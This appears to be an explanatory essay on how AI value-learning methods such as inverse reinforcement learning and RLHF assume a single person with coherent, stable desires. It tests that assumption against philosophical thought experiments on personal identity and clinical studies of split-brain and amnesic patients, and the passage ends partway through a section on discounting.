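# Is there a single self with stable desires? Personal identity, changing preferences and AI value learning

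## What value learning assumes about a person

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people want from their behaviour, choices or statements, so that it can act accordingly. Artificial intelligence researchers turned to it because nobody has written down everything people care about in a form a computer can use. Their methods borrow from economics and decision theory the assumption that each person is a single self with one consistent, lasting set of desires. Philosophers have long argued over whether such a self exists, and psychologists and survey researchers have collected evidence on how stable people's desires are. If the assumption is wrong, a value learner may be estimating something that does not exist.

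A value learner takes a record of a person's past behavior, such as which routes they took to work, how they rated answers, or when they switched a robot off. From that record, it produces a single score for each possible outcome, including outcomes the person has never encountered.

### Preferences, utilities and rewards

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this ranking may stand for a disposition to choose the option, for liking it more, or for a judgement that it is better all things considered. A smoker may reach for a cigarette, enjoy it, and judge that she would be better off without it, so the designers of a value learner partly settle what she prefers when they choose one of these meanings. It is also disputed whether the ranking exists before somebody asks about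 it.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, it ranks options by expected utility, the average of these numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions.

Machine learning uses a similar function, the reward function, which scores each state of the world together with the action an agent takes in it. The agent's objective is the sum of these scores over time. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from the "reward hypothesis", that maximising the expected sum of a single reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this. A sum of step-by-step scores cannot easily express the wish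 to keep a promise, because the value of an act today depends on what somebody said last month, and the reward function can reflect that only if the designer has included it in the description of today's state.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The researcher describes the situation as a set of states and possible actions, records what the person does in each state, and uses an algorithm to search for a reward function that would make that behaviour the best available. Ng and Russell recognised that many different reward functions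 meet this condition.

People, however, do not behave optimally, and an IRL algorithm therefore needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces what she does. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most algorithms take the person to be either optimal or noisily so in one of two standard ways. The more familiar of the two is Boltzmann rationality:

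P(action) is proportional to exp(β × value of the action)

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and β measures how reliably the person picks what is better for her. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option. The "value" is the total reward she can expect if she takes the action and does as well as possible afterwards. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) explains that the usual version shrinks later rewards by the same factor for every step of delay. This assumes that a person never reverses her ranking of two future rewards merely because both have come closer.

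The same formula covers far more than demonstrations of a task. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat nearly any human signal as a choice from a set of options, some of them unspoken. Someone who compares two robot movements chooses between two. Someone who demonstrates a movement has implicitly chosen it from all the movements she could have made, and someone who hits the off switch has rejected the alternative of leaving the robot to carry on. The learner begins with a probability for each candidate reward function r, multiplies it by the probability that a person with that r would have made the observed choice, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With many choices, if each depends only on r, the rule becomes:

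P(r | all choices) is proportional to P(r) × P(choice 1 | r) × P(choice 2 | r) × …

That line contains much of what value learning assumes about a person. Every factor uses the same r, with no index for time or person, so choices made at twenty and at sixty are both treated as evidence about the same r.

### Learning from ratings

People can recognise some behaviour that they would find hard to demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors watch pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and say which they preferred. One neural network, the reward predictor, learned to fit their choices. A second learned to act in ways the predictor scored highly, and new clips of its behaviour went back to the contractors. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip,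 for which it is unclear how to write a reward function by hand. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce outputs that a learned predictor of human ratings scores highly.

To turn verdicts into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have applied to paired comparisons since 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

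Suppose that answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The predicted probability that the rater chooses A is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability because only the difference matters, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The model is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1. With the same scores and β = 5, the rater would choose A more than 99 times in a hundred. Training reverses the calculation and estimates the scores from the choices, so if raters choose A 73 times and B 27 times, the algorithm estimates that A's score is about 1 higher.

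Two details of the 2017 experiment are relevant to what the model assumes about a rater. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that any given answer was random, because people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate however obvious the better clip is. (In the example, this lowers 0.73 to 0.71.) They also left a pair of clips out of the database when a contractor declared the two impossible to compare, so the algorithm learned nothing from those judgments, although it did learn from ratings of "equal".

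Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the procedure for language models in three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. Lambert adds that RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes instruction tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Whether a proof or a piece of code is correct does not depend on what the rater likes, so preferences largely govern style and other qualities that are hard to specify. Even so, Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, finds that most widely used AI systems still rest on the assumption that acting in line with people's preferences means acting in line with their values.

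### Coherence, stability and a single subject

The 73 verdicts for A and 27 for B could have come from a rater with a mild, constant leaning towards A. They could also have come from a rater who chose A seventy-three times in a row, then changed her mind and chose B every time after that, or from a couple sharing an account, one of whom always picks A and the other always B. The Bradley-Terry model returns the same two scores in each case and treats the 27 verdicts for B as noise. To do so, it must assume that the preferences behind the verdicts are coherent at any one time, stable over time, and held by one subject, so that choices made years apart are evidence about the same thing. Each of these assumptions can fail while the other two hold.

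Coherence means that a person's preferences at one time contain no contradictions. A woman looking for a flat might prefer the cheap one to the central one, the central one to the quiet one, and the quiet one to the cheap one. She might give these answers every year for thirty years and clearly be the same person throughout. Yet no three scores can reproduce her preferences, because the cheap flat would have to score higher than the quiet one and also lower. If she gives each answer 73 per cent of the time, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are equal, so the fitted model predicts a 50 per cent chance of either choice in every pair, even though she has a clear preference in each. Assuming coherence also lets the model predict choices she has never been asked to make. If it has given three options scores of 2, 1 and 0, it predicts that she will choose the top one over the bottom one 88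 per cent of the time.

A person's preferences can be consistent at any one time and still be unstable. A man might prefer the city to the suburb and the suburb to the countryside at twenty-five, then hold the reverse ranking at fifty, while remembering his earlier view and regarding it as his own. If a learner pools equal amounts of data from both ages, it will infer that he is indifferent, which he never was. A defender of the method can answer that the state should include his age, so that a single reward function gives the city a high score at twenty-five and a low score at fifty. This keeps the formula intact, but if the scores can differ freely with age, his choices at twenty-five no longer provide the evidence the learner was collecting about what he wants at fifty.

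The assumption of a single subject is harder to see, because a record of choices can look consistent even when the assumption is false. Suppose two flatmates with identical, unchanging tastes share a music account. Their listening record shows no contradiction or drift, though each of them produced half of it, and this does no harm as long as the learner only picks songs. But if it asks who should have the one spare concert ticket, both flatmates answer "me", and only one of them can have it. A similar question arises within one life. A woman of thirty and the woman of seventy she will become may both want the same money "for me". Spending it early is a trade she makes with herself if they are one subject, but uses up money another person will need if they are not.

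The lecture notes *Preferences and How to Learn Them* describe a "multiple self" approach from economics, which treats a choice as the result of a vote among several sets of preferences. Their example is procrastination, where the present self chooses and a future self suffers the consequences. The learner still has to determine which set of preferences it should serve.

Practitioners know that the assumptions are doubtful. The slides for *Lecture 8* of the course accompanying Lambert's RLHF Book cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as the justification for fitting one score, but add that essentially none of its conditions hold in RLHF, since preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that alignment with a person's "rewards" assumes preferences are static, complete, and independent of context and other people. Their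 list includes stability and part of coherence but not the assumption of a single subject, perhaps because the notation, which has only one r, already builds it in.

There is evidence that the noisy-choice model is useful even though it is false. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that Boltzmann noise approximates many known systematic biases well once the learner estimates β from the person's behaviour, and that the serious harm comes from setting β too high. Estimating β helps with a careless rater, but much less with the man who moved to the countryside or the couple with one account, because a lower β only makes the learner put less weight on each choice, without showing that the choices fall into two groups.

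### How much a learner needs to know

How much these failures matter depends on what the machine is for. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 experiment, distinguished two aims in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the reference site Arbital. A narrow learner infers the goals a person is pursuing at the moment, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anybody. An ambitious learner tries to learn the person's preferences about very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow.

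Narrow value learning assumes little about a person. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving as an example of a task in which people trade off several aims that they could not easily write down. They showed that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. For this purpose, the driver's preferences need to be consistent and stable only while she is driving. The result does not depend on what she will want in ten years, or on whether she will then be the same person in any deep sense. Where her preferences are inconsistent, Christiano would accept a machine that does at least as well as a human and makes only improvements that people would reliably recognise.

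The two aims are the ends of a scale. In *What is narrow value learning?*, Rohin Shah describes a system that learns what food someone likes as very specific, and one that learns her life goals and helps her achieve them as very general. The more general the system, the more it relies on the three assumptions. Christiano doubted that people could stay at the narrow end for good, because a sufficiently capable machine will make better long-term plans than its users can, and they will want to use its plans.

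The most ambitious form of value learning depends entirely on its assumptions about the person. Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* defines it as learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, so that a machine maximising it can do better for them than they could themselves. To do better than a person by her own standards, the learner cannot just copy her. It must separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it, which Christiano argues is very hard even with unlimited data.

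Shah's definition gives the learner impossible resources, including the power to place a person in any simulated situation, with invented memories of the life that led there, and watch what she does. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, objected that someone with different experiences ends up as a different person with different values, so observations from many simulated lives will not add up to one complete and consistent utility function. Shah replied that the learner could begin with the person as she is now and count everything up to the present as part of her. He also conceded that if Dai is right, any scheme in which a machine maximises a person's true utility function is doomed, however it finds that function. Starting from the present also does not settle what she will come to value. Shah broadly agreed that someone who hears one convincing moral argument and misses another may end up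 with different life goals than if she had heard only the second. A third participant hoped that this would rarely happen with the things he cared about most.

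## Thought experiments on being the same person over time

Wei Dai's remark that different experiences would turn someone into a different person could mean that that person's character and values would change, or that the person would cease to exist and somebody else would take their place. The second meaning concerns numerical identity, or whether a being at one time and a being at another are one thing or two. Eric Olson warns against confusing the two meanings in *Personal Identity*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If we ask whether a woman who has lost much of her memory is still the person she was, we already assume that she existed before the loss and exists now.

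Either possibility would mislead a value learner that pools choices made decades apart. Philosophers have mostly used imaginary cases to work out what it would mean for one person to take another's place. In these cases, a body, a memory and a character that normally stay together are separated.

### The main accounts

John Locke argued in 1694 that personal identity depends on consciousness. He defined a person as a thinking being that "can consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times and places". On his view, you are the person who did something long ago if your consciousness reaches back to it, whatever has happened to your body or soul since. Later philosophers turned this into the memory criterion, under which a past person is you if you can now remember an experience she had. Olson doubts that Locke held exactly this view.

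David Hume took people to be bundles of perceptions. Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher whose thought experiments are used throughout the modern debate, explains this theory in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*. On this theory, a life is a long series of thoughts, sensations and other mental events, linked by causal relations such as the one between an experience and a later memory of it. Parfit called the Buddha the first bundle theorist, and he quotes a Buddhist text that compares a person to a carriage, which is only a name for wooden parts in a certain arrangement.

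Most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century hold some version of the psychological-continuity view, which says that a future being is you if it inherits your memories, beliefs, preferences and capacity for reasoning in the right way. Bernard Williams defended a bodily view instead, and Olson is a leading animalist, who holds that we are human organisms and last as long as the organism does. Animalism fits our sense that an ultrasound picture of a twelve-week foetus shows someone who will grow up, though no adult is psychologically continuous with a foetus of that age. Olson also points out that the organism now sitting in your chair has a human brain and appears to think. If you are something other than that organism, there are two thinkers in the chair, and you have no obvious way of knowing which one you are.

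On the remaining view, identity is a further fact beyond any continuity of body or mind. A soul would provide such a fact, though some philosophers believe in the fact without believing in souls. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit calls the opposing view reductionism, which holds that a person's identity over time just consists in more particular facts about brains, bodies and mental events. If identity were a further fact, we could not detect it from any record of behaviour, and perhaps not from anything else. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) recalls Locke and Kant's observation that a series of souls might pass on the same memories without anyone noticing the change. He concluded that our experiences give us no reason to believe in such souls.

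### Forgotten floggings and borrowed memories

In 1785 Thomas Reid imagined a brave officer who was flogged as a boy for robbing an orchard, captured an enemy flag as a young man, and became a general late in life. The officer remembered the flogging. The general remembered capturing the flag but had completely forgotten the flogging. If identity consists in direct memory, as the memory criterion holds, then the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. This is impossible because identity is transitive (if x is y and y is z, then x is z), so identity cannot consist in direct memory.

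The usual fix is to count indirect memory links as well as direct ones. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) distinguished psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having a lasting trait. Continuity requires only overlapping chains of these links. The general may have no direct link to the boy, but he is linked to the officer, who is linked to the boy. Continuity is transitive, as identity is, while connectedness is not transitive and comes in degrees. Parfit later gave a rough threshold for memory, counting the connections as strong if there are at least half as many over each day as in most actual lives.

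Joseph Butler objected, before Reid did, that any account of this kind is circular. I can remember only my own experiences, so to count an apparent memory of paying a fine as real, we must already know that I paid it. Memory therefore cannot be what makes me the person who paid. Parfit answers with an idea borrowed from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. I have a quasi-memory of an experience if I seem to remember it, somebody did have it, and my seeming to remember it depends causally on that experience in the right way. The person who had the experience need not be me.

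To show that the idea of having another person's memories makes sense, Parfit imagined that surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Italy, but she now seems to remember lightning striking both a bell-tower in Venice and the red funnel of a passing tug. Paul remembers it too, and has kept the newspaper that reported it. Jane should conclude that she knows how the lightning looked to Paul. If memories could come from other people, we could describe the links within a life before asking whose life it was.

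Even chains of memory leave gaps, since nobody remembers anything from a night of dreamless sleep. Most current versions of the theory therefore count any mental state that helps to cause a later one. You hold your beliefs and preferences this morning partly because you held them while you were asleep last night. On these versions, the persistence of a person's desires is part of what makes them the same person over time.

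### Williams's two stories and the combined spectrum

In "The Self and the Future" (1970), Williams told one story twice. In the first telling, a machine swaps all the memories and character traits of two people, A and B. Before the swap, the experimenter says he will give one of the resulting people a large sum of money and torture the other. He asks A and B to choose, on selfish grounds, who gets which. It seems sensible for A to ask that the money go to B's body, since that is where A's memories will be, so the psychological view looks right.

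In the second telling, someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that he will first erase your memories. Then he says that he will also change your character and give you invented memories, that these will be copied from another man, and finally that the other man will receive yours. Williams thought that none of these additions would give you a reason to stop being afraid. Yet with the last one, the story has become the first story told from A's side. This version is an argument against the premise that a person goes wherever her psychology goes.

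Parfit credited Williams with showing how natural it is to believe that "Shall I survive?" must have an answer, that the answer must be all or nothing, and that we might get it wrong. He designed several ranges of cases to undermine those beliefs. In the physical spectrum, surgeons replace 1 per cent of someone's cells with exact duplicates in the first case, 2 per cent in the second, and so on up to 100 per cent. If small steps can never end a life, as Williams's story suggests, then the person survives the loss of her entire body as well, which undermines the view that Williams's argument was meant to support, that survival depends on the body.

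Parfit's combined spectrum is a series of imagined cases in which surgeons change more and more of his body and mind together. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe a version that ends with Greta Garbo. In the first cases, only a few of Parfit's cells and memories are different, and he has plainly survived. In the last, the surgeons have built someone with Garbo's body and mind, and he plainly has not. Either a handful of cells and memories somewhere in between makes the difference between living and dying, or there are cases in which the question of whether he survives has no answer. Pomona College's *Parfit's combined spectrum* explains that the argument targets the belief that questions about identity always have a determinate answer.

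Parfit called the question "empty" for cases in the middle of such a range. He compared it to asking whether people who start a club with the same name and rules as a defunct one have revived the old club or founded a new one. Once we know who met, when, and under what rules, there is nothing left to discover. A believer in souls can reply that there is a sharp line nobody could ever locate. Parfit claimed only to have made this reply implausible, not to have disproved it.

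### Teletransportation and division

The teletransporter separates psychological continuity from the body completely. A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in a traveller's body while destroying it. The scanner sends this record to Mars, where a machine builds an exact replica out of new matter, down to the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. If the replica is the traveller, survival requires neither the same body nor the same brain.

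In the sequel, a new scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. He talks by video link to his replica, who promises to look after his wife and children and finish his book. When one pinches himself, the other feels nothing, and they are clearly two people. This version counts against the premise that psychological continuity with someone is enough to be him. Parfit nevertheless maintained that the dying man's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival. His main argument for this uses a different case, division or "fission", which David Wiggins had described earlier.

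Suppose that Parfit is one of identical triplets, and that an accident fatally injures his body and his two brothers' brains. If surgeons move his whole brain into one brother's body, the man who wakes up seems to be Parfit, much as a patient who receives a new heart is still the patient. People have also survived when a stroke or injury put one hemisphere of the brain out of action. So Parfit should survive if the surgeons transplant one hemisphere and destroy the other. (He assumes that his two hemispheres are equally capable and that surgeons can divide the lower brain too, which he admits will probably never be possible.)

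Now the surgeons transplant both halves, one into each brother. Both men wake up with Parfit's character and seem to remember his life. Parfit concluded that he would be neither man, although this would mean that the second successful transplant had somehow turned the first into a failure. He cannot be only one of them, because neither has a better claim than the other. He cannot be both, because one thing cannot be identical with two, and the men might live far apart and meet years later without recognising each other.

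Parfit then compares this outcome with the single transplant. His relation to the first man is the same as it would have been if the surgeons had destroyed the other hemisphere, and in that case it would have contained everything anyone wants from survival. The existence of a second man does not diminish it. The relation therefore still contains everything that matters, although identity is lost, so identity is not what matters. Parfit wrote that regarding the operation as death would be like regarding it as death to take a drug that doubles one's years of life. The only difference is that after division the extra years run concurrently.

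According to a handout on MIT OpenCourseWare, the argument depends heavily on the premise that you cannot go from surviving to not surviving just because there are more of you. Philosophers who accept this premise can still resist the conclusion. David Lewis held that if a division lies ahead, there are already two people, who share a body and every thought until the operation separates them, as two roads may share the same stretch before they fork. Both people survive, so identity can still matter. A drawback of this view is that the number of people in a room today may depend on what a surgeon does next year.

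Animalists can reject the argument at its first step. For them, moving a brain is like moving a liver, and the patient stays behind with an empty head. Olson admits that this is hard to accept, but he asks you to imagine that a tumour will kill you unless doctors replace your brain with a donor's. You would lose all your memories and plans, yet it is not obvious that the operation would fail to save your life.

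### Survival by degrees

Parfit used fusion to argue that what matters in survival comes in degrees, which he noted division alone does not establish. In his example, two people's bodies grow together while they are unconscious, and one person wakes with quasi-memories of both lives. Compatible desires can coexist in this person. If one of the two meant to visit Venice and the other Padua, the new person means to visit both. Incompatible desires of equal strength cancel out, so a Labour voter who hates red hair, fused with a Conservative who loves it, becomes a floating voter with no opinion about red hair. Parfit thought this was neither clearly survival nor clearly death, and noted that many people welcome treatments that change some of their desires.

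Parfit also imagined beings whose bodies last forever but whose memories fade, ambitions change, and characters slowly alter. Every part of such a life is continuous with every later part, but parts far enough apart have no direct connections. If one of these beings says "I did that", a listener can infer almost nothing about what the speaker now remembers or wants. Saying "an earlier self did that" would be more informative. Parfit suggested that we could talk about our own lives in the same way, with each speaker free to decide where one self ends and the next begins.

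Parfit (1973) compared this with kinship. In one sense all our relatives are equally our relatives, but a parent is a closer relative than a distant cousin. Similarly, a woman of seventy may be the same person as she was at ten but have very few psychological connections to that girl. The further claim that connectedness matters more than continuity is less well supported. Parfit thought it was clearly true of his imaginary beings who reproduce by division, but conceded that for human survival it needed more argument than he had space to give.

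### Agents, stories and the value of intuitions

Christine Korsgaard answered Parfit in 1989 with an argument about action. A person has only one body to act with, so when her motives conflict she has to decide what she, as a whole, will do. Most of what she does also takes time. A student who begins a medical degree must regard the doctor who will one day use the degree as herself, and by studying she helps to create that doctor. This gives her a practical reason to regard herself as one agent over time, whether or not she has a soul and however many memories she will share with the doctor. But this reason extends only about as far as her plans. If she has planned her career but never thought about her old age, she has less reason of this kind to identify with the eighty-year-old she will become.

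Marya Schechtman, in a book of 1996, argued that philosophers had concentrated on the wrong question. People mostly care about which actions, traits and experiences are truly someone's own. Narrative views, as Schechtman (2011) describes them in *Personal identity*, define the unity of a person's life as the unity of a narrative. In her own version, a person constitutes herself by understanding her life as an unfolding story, which she must be able to tell in part when asked and which must fit the basic facts. (A man who believes he is Napoleon fails the second test.)

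In 2004, Galen Strawson rejected both the claim that everyone naturally experiences their life as a story and the claim that everyone ought to. He knows he is the same human being as the child he once was, but he has little sense that the self he now experiences existed in childhood or will exist in old age. This is one person's testimony, though psychologists have since measured how connected people feel to their future selves and found that it varies. If people like Strawson exist, defenders of a narrative view must either deny that such people have unified lives or define a story so loosely that almost any remembered sequence counts as one.

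W. V. Quine raised a more general worry about the method. He doubted that our words have any force in unprecedented circumstances beyond what past needs have given them. Parfit replied that these cases arouse strong beliefs in most of us, and that the beliefs are about ourselves, not about words. This is a good answer when he is using the cases to find out what people believe, especially since he goes on to argue that some of those beliefs are false. It helps him less when an argument uses an intuition as a premise, such as that a person goes where her brain goes. Williams got opposite reactions to the same events by describing them differently, which is a reason to distrust both reactions. The intuitions may also not be widely shared. Olson writes that most people feel immediately drawn to psychological views, but then narrows this to "most Western philosophy teachers and students, anyway".

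Parfit was less troubled that some of his cases could never happen. Einstein learned something by asking what he would see if he travelled alongside a beam of light, which is also impossible. The one feature of division that might have been impossible in principle is the splitting of a stream of consciousness, and Parfit believed that this had already happened in patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected.

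Philosophers remain divided on personal identity. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,615 of them answered the question on personal identity. Respondents could endorse more than one view. Some 44 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 19 per cent a biological view and 15 per cent a further-fact view, while 32 per cent gave some other answer. On the teletransporter, 35 per cent chose survival and 40 per cent death. On replacing the brain with a digital emulation, 27 per cent chose survival and 54 per cent death.

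More respondents therefore support the psychological view than believe that a person survives the teletransporter. The two answers are compatible, because some psychological theorists require psychological continuity to have its normal cause, the continued existence of the brain. Of those who answered the survey's question on vagueness, about 24 per cent favoured the epistemic view, which holds that even a word like "bald" has a sharp boundary that we cannot know. Someone who holds that view need not accept that, in the middle of the combined spectrum, there is sometimes no answer to whether the original person survives.

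### What follows for desires

Suppose that Parfit is right about degrees, and that a man of fifty-five chose a job in the city over one by the sea when he was twenty-five. In the learner's formula, that choice counts as much as one he made last week. A designer could change this by raising each factor to a power w between 0 and 1:

P(r | all choices) is proportional to P(r) × P(choice 1 | r)^w₁ × P(choice 2 | r)^w₂ × …

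The learner counts a choice in full when w = 1 and ignores it when w = 0. If a city lover was four times as likely as a sea lover to make the old choice, a learner with w = ½ treats the city lover as only twice as likely to make it.

For predicting the man's tastes, w should depend on how fast the particular taste tends to fade, since that is what weakens his old choice as evidence. No thought experiment can measure that rate. How closely he is connected to his younger self is the wrong measure, because connectedness covers memories, intentions, beliefs and traits together, and any one of them can last when the others have gone. He may have forgotten most of his twenties and still love cities, or remember them vividly and have come to loathe cities. Parfit also discussed the separate question of whether a desire the man has lost still has some claim on him.

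A person's desires can therefore change while they remain the same person, and the division case shows that wanting the same things does not make two people one person. Just after the operation, the two men have the same desires, and Parfit's past choices are equally good evidence about both, although on his own account neither is Parfit. As with the flatmates who both wanted the concert ticket, identity matters only when a learner has to decide which of the two men owns Parfit's house.

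When a learner pools the choices of a couple with equally strong and opposite tastes, it treats them as if they had fused into one person. The fitted reward function represents the preferences of that fused person, who would be indifferent, and satisfying those preferences may please neither partner.

Some desires are about identity. Stuart Armstrong, who has written extensively on learning human values, points out that when he wants to stay alive, happy and curious, he wants this to happen to him. Even his altruistic wishes are for good experiences to happen to someone, not just to occur. He was unsure whether such preferences fit easily into the standard format of a reward function plus a behavioural model. The designer or the learner needs some criterion for which future states contain a particular person before a reward function can reward that person's survival.

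In ordinary life, a living human body is a good enough criterion for being the same person, because every choice she has faced so far kept her body and her psychology together. For the same reason, a learner cannot infer from her past choices whether she would want to use a teletransporter. The learner could ask her, but she might give opposite answers to Williams's two stories. If Parfit is right, her wish to be the person who wakes up on Mars may also rest on a false belief about what ordinary survival involves. The learner would then have to decide whether to correct that belief as a mistake or respect it as part of what she wants.

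## Clinical cases of divided brains, memory loss and dementia

Parfit took his real-life example of a divided stream of consciousness from people with severe epilepsy. When drugs fail to control their seizures, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain, to stop seizures spreading from one side to the other. Psychologists have questioned the two hemispheres of such patients separately, and asked one patient about likes, dislikes and ambitions in this way. Other researchers have studied people with amnesia or dementia, who have lost much of their memory but still make choices.

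### Questioning one hemisphere at a time

Each hemisphere receives what the eyes see on the opposite side and controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere can produce speech. To test a split-brain patient, the experimenter has them look at a dot in the middle of a screen and flashes a word to one side of it for about a tenth of a second, before the eyes can move. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, give the example of a patient who sees "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. He says that he saw only "dog", but when he uses his left hand to draw what he saw, he draws a fire, and he never reports a hot dog.

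Drawing a fire shows that the right hemisphere can process a word, but not that it has desires of its own. The critic Donald MacKay argued that a split brain is not a split mind unless each half has its own way of valuing events and setting goals. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, tried to meet this test with a boy known as P.S. His right hemisphere could not produce speech, but it could process language well enough for him to answer questions by arranging Scrabble letters. The examiner asked aloud, "Would you spell the name of your favorite blank?", and then flashed the missing word, "girl", to the left of the dot. P.S. could not say what the word was, but his left hand, with occasional help from the right, spelled his girlfriend's name.

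When the flashed word was "job", he spelled "automobile race". Asked aloud soon afterwards what he would like to do for a living, he said, "Oh, be a draftsman, I guess." These answers may not show conflicting desires, because the first question was what job he would pick if he had his choice, and a boy with an intact brain might also dream of racing cars but expect to work as a draftsman.

In a more systematic test, P.S. rated each of sixteen words by pointing to a number from 1 (good) to 7 (bad). His ratings were consistently worse when the words were presented to his right hemisphere. About a month later, he used a five-point scale to rate a new list of sixteen words about his own life. This time the two hemispheres gave the same rating to twelve words and differed by more than one point only on "dope". LeDoux and colleagues compared the first result to the right hemisphere being in a bad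 mood. If that is right, his hemispheres had much the same tastes but were in different moods on the day of the first test. But the second test used different words and a different scale, which may explain some of the later agreement.

LeDoux and colleagues concluded that each of P.S.'s hemispheres had its own system for valuing events, but they cautioned that his case showed what can exist, not what normally exists. No split-brain patient before him had such extensive language in the right hemisphere. When he was about two, he also had severe convulsions that began in the left side of his brain, and these may have affected how his brain developed.

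### One agent or two?

In *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) found that two split-brain patients could respond to things on the left with either hand or aloud, though textbooks had taught for decades that such patients could do so only with the left hand. As expected, the patients could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But they could report that something had appeared anywhere in view, and they did much better than chance at locating and identifying it. How they answered made no difference, even on trials where they felt confident. Pinto and colleagues concluded that split-brain surgery divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

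Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) replied that the hemispheres could be cueing each other. A tiny eye or face movement started by one hemisphere might be enough to signal to the other which of a few possible pictures had appeared. Deeper nerve pathways, which the surgeons leave intact, could also carry some of the information. Discover magazine pointed out that both of Pinto's patients had been operated on decades earlier, so their brains had had a long time to adapt.

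Pinto and Volz then joined de Haan, Corballis and colleagues in writing a review, *Split-Brain* (2020), which judged the evidence insufficient to decide whether these patients have one consciousness or two. In daily life, the patients behave normally and say they feel unchanged, though nobody has systematically observed them outside the laboratory in much detail. That would fit either a single agent whose experience is badly coordinated, like a film with the sound out of sync, or two agents who have learned to act together.

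In 2025, Bekir and colleagues reported on three new patients with a completely severed corpus callosum and one, BT, who had kept about a centimetre of it at the back. One of the three, TJ, could point to where the experimenter had touched her hand in all 26 trials when she answered with the same hand, but in only 4 of 30 when she had to show the matching place on her other hand. BT made no mistakes in either condition. The researchers had expected his remaining fibres to carry only visual information, but he showed no disconnection in touch, language or spatial tasks either. He had had about six years to recover, and the brain may be able to reorganise around a small remnant.

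Bekir and colleagues see their three complete cases as evidence against Pinto's account. But the sample is small, and one of the three patients built every pattern in a block-building test with either hand. The patients were also tested six months to three years after surgery, so both groups of researchers may have described their own patients correctly.

The newer studies tested whether patients could count fingers, locate touches and copy patterns, but none asked patients what they wanted, so the direct evidence about divided desires still comes mainly from P.S. There may not be much more to come, because these patients are "rapidly decreasing in numbers", according to Pinto in the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017).

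One anecdote about TJ matters for value learning because many value-learning systems rely on what people say about themselves. She could not arrange four blocks into a square with her right hand, and she said something was wrong with her vision. She then built most of the patterns quickly with her left hand. If the researchers' interpretation is right, her explanation was sincere but false, because the hemisphere that produces her speech lacked the information it needed.

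### Choosing for a future one cannot imagine

A motorcycle accident left a man known as K.C. with damage to several brain regions, including the hippocampus, which people need to remember events. He could not remember past experiences or imagine future ones. In *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011) found that he still valued delayed rewards in an orderly way and discounted them at a rate within the range of healthy people.

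Discounting means valuing a reward less because it comes later. To measure it, a researcher offers someone a choice between $100 after a delay and a smaller sum now, and varies the smaller sum until the person finds the two equally attractive. Someone who is indifferent between $80 now and $100 in a year has discounted the later payment by $20.

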